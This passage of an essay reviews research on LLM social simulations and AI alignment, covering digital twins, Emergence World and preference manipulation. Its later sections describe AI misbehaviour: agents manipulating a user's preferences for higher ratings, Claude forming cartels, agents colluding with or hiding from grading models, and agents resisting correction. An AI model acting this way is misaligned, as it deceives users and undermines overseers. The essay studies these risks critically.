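Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans and compared each simulated person's answers to 150 survey questions with the real person's. When participants repeated the survey, they gave the same answer only 79.5 per cent of the time, so the researchers use this figure as a benchmark. An earlier version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85 per cent. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that this figure was the simulation's accuracy divided by participants' own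 consistency. The table applies the same division to the current results.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |

The ratios look high partly because a method that uses no information about the person already scores 75 per cent. Interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. Scores can also exceed 100 per cent. If a woman answers yes to a question 80 per cent of the time, at random, two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a simulation that always answers yes matches her 80 per cent of the time.

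On the games played for real money, the simulations were about as far off as a guess that everybody makes the average choice.

Peng and colleagues got much weaker results. They built "digital twins", simulations of particular people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then gave the twins and the same people 19 other studies, many of them new, with 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article. Their accuracy score falls as the distance between the twin's answer and the person's grows. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated how well the twins' answers tracked differences between people.

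| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model hundreds of answers about a person did not make its predictions significantly more accurate than giving it demographic facts alone, but it did help the model rank people. In Peng and colleagues' illustration, two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. The model might predict 3 for both from demographic facts alone, and 3 and 5 when it also has the other answers. Both sets of predictions are off by one point for each person, but the second puts the two people in the right order.

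The two projects differ in ways that could explain the gap. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and asked about religion, family and politics, which people also discuss in a two-hour interview. Peng and colleagues asked about less familiar matters and mainly used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, though other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' checks and found that their best simulations agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with a simulation given no personal information 64 per cent of the time. The personal information clearly had an effect, but this doesn't show that the newer model would do as well on unfamiliar questions.

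Accuracy figures mean little without a simple baseline. In a study of 1,511 Serbian adults, models predicted whether people would like, share or ignore social media posts. They matched 70.7 per cent of reactions, according to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, but always guessing the most common reaction would have matched about 79.3 per cent. When the researchers looked only at likes and dislikes and corrected for how common each was, the best models were right about 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for chance. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes from personality questionnaires that a low average error does not show that a model is imitating a particular person.

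### Predicting average effects

Errors about individuals can cancel out, so a simulation that imitates individual tenants poorly might still predict how a policy affects tenants on average. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, using 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 play respondents with different profiles under each experiment's conditions, and took the difference between the average answers in each condition as the predicted effect.

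Across 476 effects, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for studies not yet published when the model's training data ended. Memorized results can't explain that accuracy, although the model may have learned from similar experiments.

*Nature* published a later version in July 2026. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 was good at ranking treatments but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with the results.

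A town deciding whether to introduce a charge needs to know how large the effect would be, as does anyone planning a real trial. The number of participants a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the effect, so a researcher who expects twice the true effect will recruit only about a quarter of the people needed. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports that human forecasters also exaggerate effects, and that GPT-4 was much less accurate on 15 large studies that included field experiments. A housing charge would be closer to a field experiment than to a survey.

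Simulations also often show an effect where there is none. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with three models, which reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects. But when the original experiment had found no effect, the models still produced a statistically significant one 68 to 83 per cent of the time. Some of the original studies may have missed real effects because people's answers vary more than a model's. Still, a town should be wary of a simulation that predicts a policy will succeed, since it might have predicted the same for a useless one.

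Predicting what a population thinks is a different task from predicting how a policy changes it. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its simulation got the direction right for 84.3 per cent of differences between groups in opinion surveys, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse on averages, typically missing the true average by about as much as the average of ten randomly chosen people would.

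### Where the errors come from

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that the model starts from its general tendencies and adjusts too little for personal information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average twin's answer was 0.25 away from the real person's but only 0.18 away from the answer the model gave without any information about the person.

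Low variation also exaggerates effects, because researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread of answers. In Park and colleagues' project, simulations based on demographic facts had only 70 per cent of the real spread on survey questions. If the same were true in experiments, it would inflate effects by a factor of about 1.4 (1 / 0.7). These simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2 across five experiments, so most of the exaggeration must have another cause.

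A model stereotypes people when it fills in missing information about them with patterns learned from similar people. Peng and colleagues' twins were much closer to simulations based only on demographic facts than to the people themselves. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education or income, and for people with strong political views. Park and colleagues reduced this problem by using interviews and surveys, which narrowed the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points. In a housing simulation, the people simulated poorly may be the ones the town most wants to help.

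A model's knowledge may also make its simulations less realistic. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to be right even when the people they represented were wrong. In Park and colleagues' games, simulated people stayed closer than real people to the choices that maximise earnings, a related problem that richer personal information did not solve.

Training data can make a simulation look better than it is. People tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment that the model had probably learned about, but none in a new experiment. Checking a simulation only against textbook findings could therefore be a test of the model's memory.

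Small changes to a prompt can also give the model information the researcher didn't intend. If one version of the simulated town mentions a charge on extra holds, the model may infer that flats there are unusually scarce, so the two versions differ by more than the charge. Peng and colleagues found weaker correlations where different participants received different versions of a question, and suspect this kind of inference is the reason. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls in its title for checks on whether a result holds when the set-up changes.

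### Predicting a group over time

When people react to one another, small errors about individuals can become large errors about the group. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a simple model. Suppose 100 tenants are deciding whether to join a rent strike. The first will strike alone, the second will join once one person is striking, the third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up on strike. But if a simulation mistakenly has the second tenant wait for two strikers instead of one, the first tenant strikes and nobody follows. The simulation predicts one striker instead of 100, even though it is right about 99 tenants and almost exactly right about the average number of strikers a tenant waits for.

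Too little variation would also stop the strike. Park and colleagues' simulations, which combined interviews and surveys, had 87 per cent of the real spread on survey questions. If the tenants' thresholds kept the same average but only 87 per cent of their spread, even the most willing tenant would wait for more than six others, and nobody would start. Most groups are less sensitive than this, and some outcomes hardly depend on individual differences. But researchers cannot tell which kind of group they have from the accuracy of its simulated members.

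Simulated societies become less reliable the longer they run, because each day in a simulated town starts from what the models produced the day before, whereas each simulated survey answer starts from a real question. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warned that agents' memories work less well in long runs and that their behaviour may become more uniform. It also warned that a simulation of a real event might replay what the model had learned about that event. The models of 2023 are obsolete, but a newer model would have to be tested before anyone could assume that it didn't have these problems.

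There is little direct evidence on whether simulations predict how real groups behave. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) says that researchers often simulate new social phenomena without benchmark data or a human group to compare them with, though it lists an exception, a million-user simulation of social media that the builders compared with real data. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) mentions comparisons with voter turnout, economic behaviour and the spread of information through networks, and reports that the builders of AgentSociety checked it against social indicators and two large surveys.

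Comparisons between simulated and real societies differ in how much they prove. If a builder takes residents' opinions from a survey of a real town and the simulated town then has the same mix of opinions, the simulation has only returned what the builder put in. It would be stronger evidence if the simulated town's opinions changed over a year as the real town's did.

In experiments where people play a game, repeatedly choosing to cooperate or defect with the same neighbours, the fixed network can stabilise cooperation. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that this does not happen with AI agents. Anyone who used such agents to study how stable neighbourhoods affect human cooperation could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

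A fair test for the rent town would hold back some of the data. The builder could use records up to January, publish a forecast of the charge's effects by July, and then check whether the forecast came closer to what happened than a guess that nothing would change. The forecast should cover several outcomes, such as rents, empty days and how long newcomers search, because many wrong models can get one number right. Agent-based modellers already check models against several outcomes at once, which they call pattern-oriented modelling.

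### Can researchers overcome these problems?

Larooij and Törnberg think validation is the central problem for simulated societies. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they describe two ways an agent-based model can be useful. A detailed model can be realistic enough to stand in for the world, if researchers fit it to real data and then test it. A model as simple as Schelling's can serve as a thought experiment. Simulated societies are too hard to check against real data for the first purpose and too opaque for the second. Larooij and Törnberg partly excuse this because the field is young, and their own simulation of social media is open to the same criticism.

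Anthis and colleagues are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). Stanford (2025) reports Anthis's view that models cope badly with new settings and give answers that are biased, less varied than people's, or sycophantic, meaning that they please whoever is asking. He nevertheless expected that another year of work could bring substantial improvements.

Later results partly support him. Prompting models with people's interviews and surveys instead of their demographics closed a median of 53.5 per cent of the gap between simulated and real people on the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured. Training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions closed 69.3 per cent. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses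 from 210 experiments, which made its predictions for studies outside that set align 36 per cent better with people's answers.

But this progress doesn't answer Larooij and Törnberg, because the two sides are largely discussing different things. Anthis and colleagues want simulated data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects, mostly in surveys and experiments. Larooij and Törnberg are concerned with models of whole societies. Their disagreement is about whether simulating individuals more accurately will also make simulations of groups more accurate. Park and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy about individuals doesn't guarantee accuracy about a population.

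*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* treats simulated people as unreliable substitutes for real ones in surveys and experiments, and examines how to use models' predictions alongside real answers. A researcher could survey a few hundred people, measure the model's errors in predicting their answers, and use those errors to correct its predictions for everyone else. With standard methods, the share of respondents the researcher can do without is at most the square of the correlation between predictions and answers. That limit is 4 per cent at Peng and colleagues' correlation of 0.20, or 40 people in a survey of 1,000, and would be 49 per cent at a correlation of 0.7.

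### Emergence World

A simulation can be informative even if nobody has compared it with reality. One example is Emergence World, which the company Emergence AI built to observe AI agents for weeks at a time. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in their paper on the platform that ordinary tests are too short to show how agents' behaviour drifts or how agents running on different models influence one another. Riethmüller reports in *Research simulation* that each simulated city had ten agents, which could manage resources, vote on laws and build places such as libraries and police stations.

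*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that a company ran five simulations, each controlled by a different model. Claude's simulation was the safest, while Grok's agents committed 180 crimes and died out within four days.

One run is enough to show that these agents, with these tools and rules, could destroy their own society. A test lasting a few hours could easily have missed this. The result gives a developer a good reason to look for the cause.

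One run per model is not enough to rank the models. If every city had the same 50 per cent chance of collapse, whichever model ran it, there would still be a 94 per cent chance that some of the five cities collapsed and others survived. The 180 crimes are not 180 separate pieces of evidence, because the agents shared a city and one feud could have led to many of the crimes. Even after 20 runs without a collapse, a model's true collapse rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

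The experiment also can't show what the same models would do in a real city, where buildings, police and victims don't depend on a program's rules. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* nevertheless places the project in a history of simulations moving "from entertainment to rigorous science". An incident monitor run by the OECD, an international economic organisation, listed the simulated arson and violence as an AI incident or hazard. The summary in its entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), is labelled as AI-generated and links the simulated acts to the risks of using autonomous AI in the real world.

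### When the simulated individuals are AI agents

Emergence World's agents ran on real AI models, and the town could likewise test the actual product Ana will use to find a flat. But a laboratory test can't reproduce the agent's future environment, which includes other people's agents, the landlords' responses and any rules the town adopts later.

Researchers can make the environment more realistic by putting real people in it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes six AI agents that spent two weeks on a live chat server with email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted access to a command line. Twenty researchers made ordinary requests of the agents or tried to exploit them, and the study found ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour. But researchers looking for weaknesses are not typical users, so these counts don't show how often such failures would happen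 in everyday use.

A small trial in the real town would have a different weakness. If only 5 per cent of tenants used AI agents, their extra holds would hardly affect rents, and the trial would look like a success. The trouble would begin when the other tenants adopted agents too. A simulation can vary the share of tenants using agents from 5 to 100 per cent, which no early trial can do, but its results then depend on a guess about how landlords would respond.

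The product may also change, as Claude Opus did between the two versions tested in the simulated consultancy, so results for one version may not hold for the next. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) urges researchers to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. To do this, the town would report which version of the agent it tested, the agent's instructions, how many tenants used it and how the simulated landlords set rents. It would repeat the test when any of these changed.

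## What if AI changes the people it is aligned with?

A town can retest its tenants' agents whenever a developer releases a new version, but it is harder to allow for changes in the tenants. After a year of using agents, people who once thought it rude to hold four flats may think it normal, and may say so when the town asks what rules they want. The town would then be judging the agents by a standard that the agents had influenced.

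Großmann calls this "performative target shift", adapting the name from performative prediction, in which a forecast changes what it forecasts. Suppose landlords would charge $900 for a one-bedroom flat if nobody published a forecast. A website then starts to forecast rents. Each landlord adds $50 to the forecast, hoping to get more than the going rate, and charges the average of that figure and $900. A forecast of $900 leads to a rent of $925. The website raises its forecast to $925, which leads to a rent of $937.50, and the two keep rising until they meet at $950. The forecast is now right, but rents are $50 higher than they would have been without it. A test of accuracy can't reveal the problem, because it compares the forecast with rents that the forecast has already changed.

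Some of these loops never settle. Großmann cites research on software used to assign police patrols. Police record more crime where more officers patrol, so the software sends even more officers to the same area. This buildup can continue even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

### A higher score for changing Ana's mind

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to people's preferences. In the usual mathematics of training an agent, a fixed reward function scores every action. In this paper, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change θ. The agent can therefore raise its score by doing what the person wants or by making the person easier to please.

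Suppose Ana wants a quiet flat, but few are available. She rates her AI agent from 0 to 10 in each of two weeks. If it spends both weeks looking for quiet flats, she gives it 6 each week. If it instead spends the first week sending her cheerful articles about life beside a railway, she gives it 3, because she asked for flats. But the articles change her mind, and when the agent offers her one of the many flats beside the railway in the second week, she gives it 10. The table uses invented ratings to show how Ana judges the two plans at different times.

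| Who judges | Look for quiet flats | Change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is each week | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Ana as she was at the start | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Ana as she is at the end | 6 + 6 = 12 | 8 + 10 = 18 |

If the developer trains the agent to maximise the sum of her weekly ratings, changing her mind gives a total of 13 and leaving it unchanged gives 12, so training favours manipulation even if nobody intends it.

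In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, a man who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores 100. The total over *H* steps is 100(*H* − 2). If doing nothing scores 0, influencing Bob gives a higher total once there are at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if the long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be otherwise.

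Making an AI system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait pleases people at first but loses their trust later, so a system that considers only the short term will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

### Which Ana should judge?

Judging by Ana's earlier preferences would rule out the railway articles, but it would also prevent her from changing her mind for good reasons. If she stayed with a friend by the station and loved it, her agent would still look for quiet flats. Carroll and colleagues give a more serious example of a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the start. It might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

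Using earlier preferences doesn't even remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates his life.

If an agent is judged by people's later preferences and can change them, it can influence its own evaluation, even though those preferences may seem wiser because people learn from experience. In the table, this standard favours changing Ana's mind by 18 to 12, a much larger margin than the weekly ratings give. In Bob's case, it favours influence from the first step instead of the third. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to ordinary RLHF, in which raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

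A third standard is what Ana would want if she knew more and had thought carefully. After a night beside the railway, she might decide that she minds the noise less than the extra rent for a quiet flat. This is coherent extrapolated volition applied to one person, and it is just as hard to check. Acting on reflective preferences can also change them. If the poet would keep his ambition after careful thought, an AI system that followed it would still lead him to a life he hated.

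A stricter rule accepts a plan only if every version of the person the system could produce would rate it at least as highly as having no AI. This rule protects both the Bob who hates conspiracy theories and the Bob who loves them, but the only plan it allows is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious. They remain hopeful because people often help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows how people's preferences will change, so they show what training can reward but don't measure how often real systems manipulate people.

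### How far can a conversation move people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how much AI can change people's opinions when used to persuade them. In three of the experiments, participants rated their support for a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised support by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9.

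The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to messages of human length and speed, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The accuracy of the claims seems to have mattered little. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect lies when more of the claims were false.

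The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give some or all of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, no effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. So a single conversation usually leaves little lasting change, but nobody yet knows what happens when someone talks to the same assistant every day.

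The participants were paid, talked to strangers and did not know whether their partner was an AI system. People who can ignore a message or ask a friend may be harder to persuade. Learning a fact can also change someone's support for a policy without changing their values, so the experiments don't show that AI altered people's deeper values.

### When everyone asks the same assistant

AI may also make people more alike without trying to persuade them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites evidence that people with access to generative AI did better creative work individually, but their work as a group became less diverse. The paper doesn't give the size of either effect. It also cites a finding that recommendation systems make people's choices more alike without making them more satisfied. These findings are about creative work and choices of what to watch or buy, so they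 are only weak evidence that people's moral or political opinions will converge.

If opinions did converge, groups might make worse decisions even as their members became better informed. Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters to judge independently. If 101 independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all followed an assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time, each would be right more often, but they would all make the same mistakes, so the majority would be right only 70 per cent of the time.

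Convergence could also make a town look better aligned than before. Residents were split 50, 30 and 20 per cent between the highest bidder, the longest wait and the greatest need, so the disagreement rate was 62 per cent. If an assistant persuaded half of the other residents to favour the highest bidder, the shares would become 75, 15 and 10 per cent, and the disagreement rate would fall to about 41 per cent. It would fall by the same amount whether the residents had heard a good argument or 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

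### Setting limits on how AI changes people

Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern how AI changes preferences instead of trying to prevent it. They argue that people form preferences partly by acting, using tools and dealing with others, so no AI system that people use regularly can leave their preferences untouched. Preferences also exist in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. Under constructive alignment, as they call their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's life within five limits:

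- It should not set the person's layers of preference against one another, for example by feeding a craving that undermines a commitment.
- The person should endorse the result when looking back.
- The person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- The factual beliefs behind those preferences should not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

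The third limit compares the person's expected preferences with a baseline, such as what they would be if the system intervened as little as possible. If Δ*ₜ* is the gap at time *t*, the rule is

Σ Δ*ₜ* ≤ *B*, and Δ*ₜ* ≤ δ at every *t*,

where *B* is a budget for total influence and δ is the largest permitted gap. Suppose Ana's dislike of noise would stay at 9 out of 10 without her agent. With it, her dislike falls to 8, 6 and then 3 over three weeks. The gaps are 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 10, so a budget of 5 would forbid this. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits only the size of the gap. If δ were 6, Ana's dislike could fall from 9 to 3 in a single week, provided the budget allowed it.

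The proposal could allow manipulation. The second limit relies on the person's judgement at the end, so an agent that has completely won Ana over to railways would pass. Other limits might stop such an agent, but each has flaws. The rule about beliefs would forbid telling her that the line is about to close, but not sending her dozens of true but one-sided articles. A small budget would restrict good teachers as well as manipulators.

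Whoever chooses the baseline also has a lot of power. Kanwal and Tran suggest it might sometimes make sense to compare an educational system with a human tutor. They accept that a system may need to intervene when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A landlords' association could use the same reasoning to call Ana's wish for quiet an unhelpful habit.

Kanwal and Tran can reply that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately, and that AI will influence people whether or not anyone sets limits. Written limits at least give people something to dispute. This is a good argument for writing limits down, but not for letting them be set by a company that profits from changing people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the limits, the choice of baseline and the measurement methods to later research.

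Asking people in advance which changes they want would help in some cases. Ana may want her agent to help her get over a fear of living alone, but not to talk her out of wanting quiet, even if both changes are equally large. Carroll and colleagues suggest that models of alignment could include people's preferences about how their preferences change. But people can also disagree with their earlier instructions. In another of their examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order some.

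### When effort no longer limits demand

AI can weaken an institution without changing anyone's preferences. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* that widespread use of AI can damage a society's ability to work out its interests and act on them through its institutions, by making those institutions' operations larger, faster and harder to understand. They think current AI is already capable enough to do this.

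Großmann draws on their work to explain how institutions rely on effort to limit how much people submit. People have always been able to submit hundreds of comments, applications or legal filings, but few did because it took too much time or money. Suppose the town asks for comments on its proposed $150 charge for extra holds. A careful letter takes two hours to write, so only 40 residents send one, and officials can read them all in ten hours. If AI cuts the writing to a minute, 2,000 residents may send letters, and reading them at the same speed would take 500 hours. A single landlord could also send 500 differently worded letters under false names.

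The officials lose information as well as time. A letter that took two hours to write showed that the writer cared about the plan. Once letters take a minute, someone who could lose her home may look no more concerned than someone with a mild opinion.

But the effort of writing a letter was never a fair test of how much people cared. A tenant with two jobs may have cared deeply but had no time to write, and AI would let her take part. Whether the change is good for the town depends on who sends the extra letters and whether officials can still respond to them. Identity checks could stop the landlord from using false names, but they would not reduce the number of genuine letters. If officials used AI to summarise the letters, residents would find it hard to see what the summary had left out.

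### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, shopping and striking. These systems also serve people because they depend on people's work and thinking.
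3. As AI replaces people, this dependence weakens, and so does people's ability to steer.
4. AI also pursues whatever these systems already reward, including things that harm people, more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one system spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. People may eventually be unable to command the resources they need to live or to reverse the change.

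Kulveit and colleagues support the second step with figures from the United States, where pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. They add that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens.

Dependence on people explains only part of why institutions serve them. Governments provide for pensioners who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote and other people care about them. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and gas and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found oil. Dependence also doesn't guarantee protection, since slave owners depended on the work of people they treated terribly. People gain power from being needed only if they can refuse to cooperate. If workers lost that power, their votes would matter more.

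The third step requires AI to replace most human work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could compete with people at almost every kind of mental work. They accept that people might still live well on investments or government payments, but point out that people could grow richer while losing influence. If consumer spending began at 70 per cent of the economy and doubled while the economy grew tenfold, its share would fall to 14 per cent. Most economic activity would then no longer be aimed at what consumers want. In a more extreme version of the argument, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford basic necessities.

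Some evidence already supports the fourth step. When El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences, the models usually became more deceptive. But people who are harmed can use AI too, for example to compare landlords' deposits or to check a company's claims.

The connections between systems in the fifth step can also protect people. A government can tax companies that replace workers, and voters can demand this. The argument therefore holds only if losses spread faster than people can correct them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to have this effect, because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make them easier to replace.

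The last step is the least certain, because a gradual change gives people many chances to notice and respond, and the loss becomes permanent only if they miss all of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses the reply that institutions will adapt, as they did to the dangers of aviation, nuclear energy and medicine. It concludes that these examples show adaptation is possible, but not that it will be good enough, because institutions can improve and still fall further behind.

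### AI as a normal technology

The broadest reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that AI is a "normal technology". Großmann attributes this view to Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who hold that people and institutions will mediate the effects of AI. Even if a model can allocate flats, officials have to buy it and councillors have to approve it before a housing office can use it, and tenants can challenge its decisions. Each step slows the change and gives people a chance to alter or stop it.

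*AI safety is not a model property* similarly argues that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model. For example, a model can harmlessly help a tenant write a letter, but the same model can write 500 letters under false names for the landlord. If each request looks ordinary, the model can't distinguish the two uses, but the housing office might be able to.

Großmann agrees that people and institutions mediate the effects of AI, but replies that AI changes institutions too. A council that must answer 2,000 letters may come to rely on AI to read them, and officials may then lose the time and skill to check its work. The council could still legally refuse to use AI, but refusing would become harder each year.

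Kulveit and colleagues can therefore agree with supporters of the normal-technology view that people will make the important decisions at first. They disagree about whether institutions will still have the ability and incentive to act on people's objections after years of relying on AI. A town could gather evidence on this by recording how often residents' objections change a decision, before and after its officials start using AI.

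## Which rules and institutions could align the group?

Suppose the town wants tenants' agents to stop holding flats they don't need. Developers could train the agents to consider how a hold harms other people. Or the town could create an institution, which is a set of rules that shapes how members of a group act, backed by monitoring and sanctions. The $150 charge on extra holds would be a small example.

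### Training agents to deal with one another

Developers have commercial reasons to train agents together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that such training would replace hand-written instructions for teams of agents. It cited an Anthropic research tool in which a team of agents beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's own test, while processing almost four times as much text. A year later, according to Anderson, public information showed only subagents being trained, but he expects more complex training to follow.

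He works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI, and he describes three kinds of training.

| Training | What earns a reward | What agents may learn by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | The team completes its task | To abandon their own task when the group wants something else, and to write messages so short that people can't follow them |
| Relative-performance | The agent contributes more than its teammates | To claim credit for others' work and hide their own |
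| Competitive | The agent does well against rivals | To exploit other agents and seek power over them |

Training against one failure can encourage another. Agents that readily follow a group are less likely to miscoordinate but more likely to collude. Training them to ignore outside influence makes them harder to draw into collusion, but they may then fight over their goals and resist correction.

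Claude's cartels in Vending Bench Arena are an example, since Anthropic partly blamed them on training to resist hostile agents. The cartels disappeared when Anthropic left out both this training and the business training, but Anderson doesn't report whether Claude then became easier for hostile agents to exploit. He doubts that a second model could solve the problem by marking down bad behaviour during training. If the behaviour still earns rewards, agents may learn to hide it or collude with the grading model.

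### Gaps that rules leave

Rules have a different weakness, which is that they cannot cover every case. Economists study this as the problem of incomplete contracts. A lease may not specify who pays when a neighbour's burst pipe ruins the floor, so landlord and tenant fall back on custom or go to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) applied this idea to AI. Developers cannot specify what an AI system should do in every case, so AI systems, like people, also need outside norms and enforcement.

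*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) studies the losses these gaps cause. Suppose an extra hold is worth $100 to Ana but costs other tenants $200 in busy weeks and $20 in quiet weeks, and the two kinds of week are equally common. The agents know which kind of week it is, but the town doesn't. Any charge above $100 stops every extra hold, including the nearly harmless ones, while a charge below $100 stops none. Allowing extra holds only in quiet weeks would make tenants as a group, including Ana, $40 a week better off on average than allowing none, but no single charge can achieve this.

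A prosocial agent, which gives some weight to other people's gains and losses, could do better. If Ana's agent gave other tenants' losses more than half the weight it gave her gains, it would make extra holds only in quiet weeks.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, rules for self-interested agents must lose some welfare. But their main condition, that in some situations the best outcome is not an equilibrium under any rule they consider, is already close to the conclusion. The town might find a better rule, for example by asking Ben's agent how much he wants the flat, though he would have a reason to exaggerate. The conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* claims only that "no common mechanism" can eliminate the loss. In the paper's simulations of language-model agents sharing a resource, prosocial agents gained more as a group than selfish ones under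 every type of contract tested.

Prosocial training also has a practical weakness. Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that it helps only when providers and users choose to deploy it. In a busy week, Ana's agent gives up $100 of her benefit for a stranger. She may gain overall if everyone's agent does the same, but if only hers does, she has a reason to replace it.

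*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a team version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a single aligned agent spread cooperation to untrained agents just by talking to them. Agents that meet once to bid for a flat would have less opportunity to influence each other this way.

### Making cooperation pay

Rules can also make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to do this. Six language models, each told to maximise its own points, played four social dilemmas.

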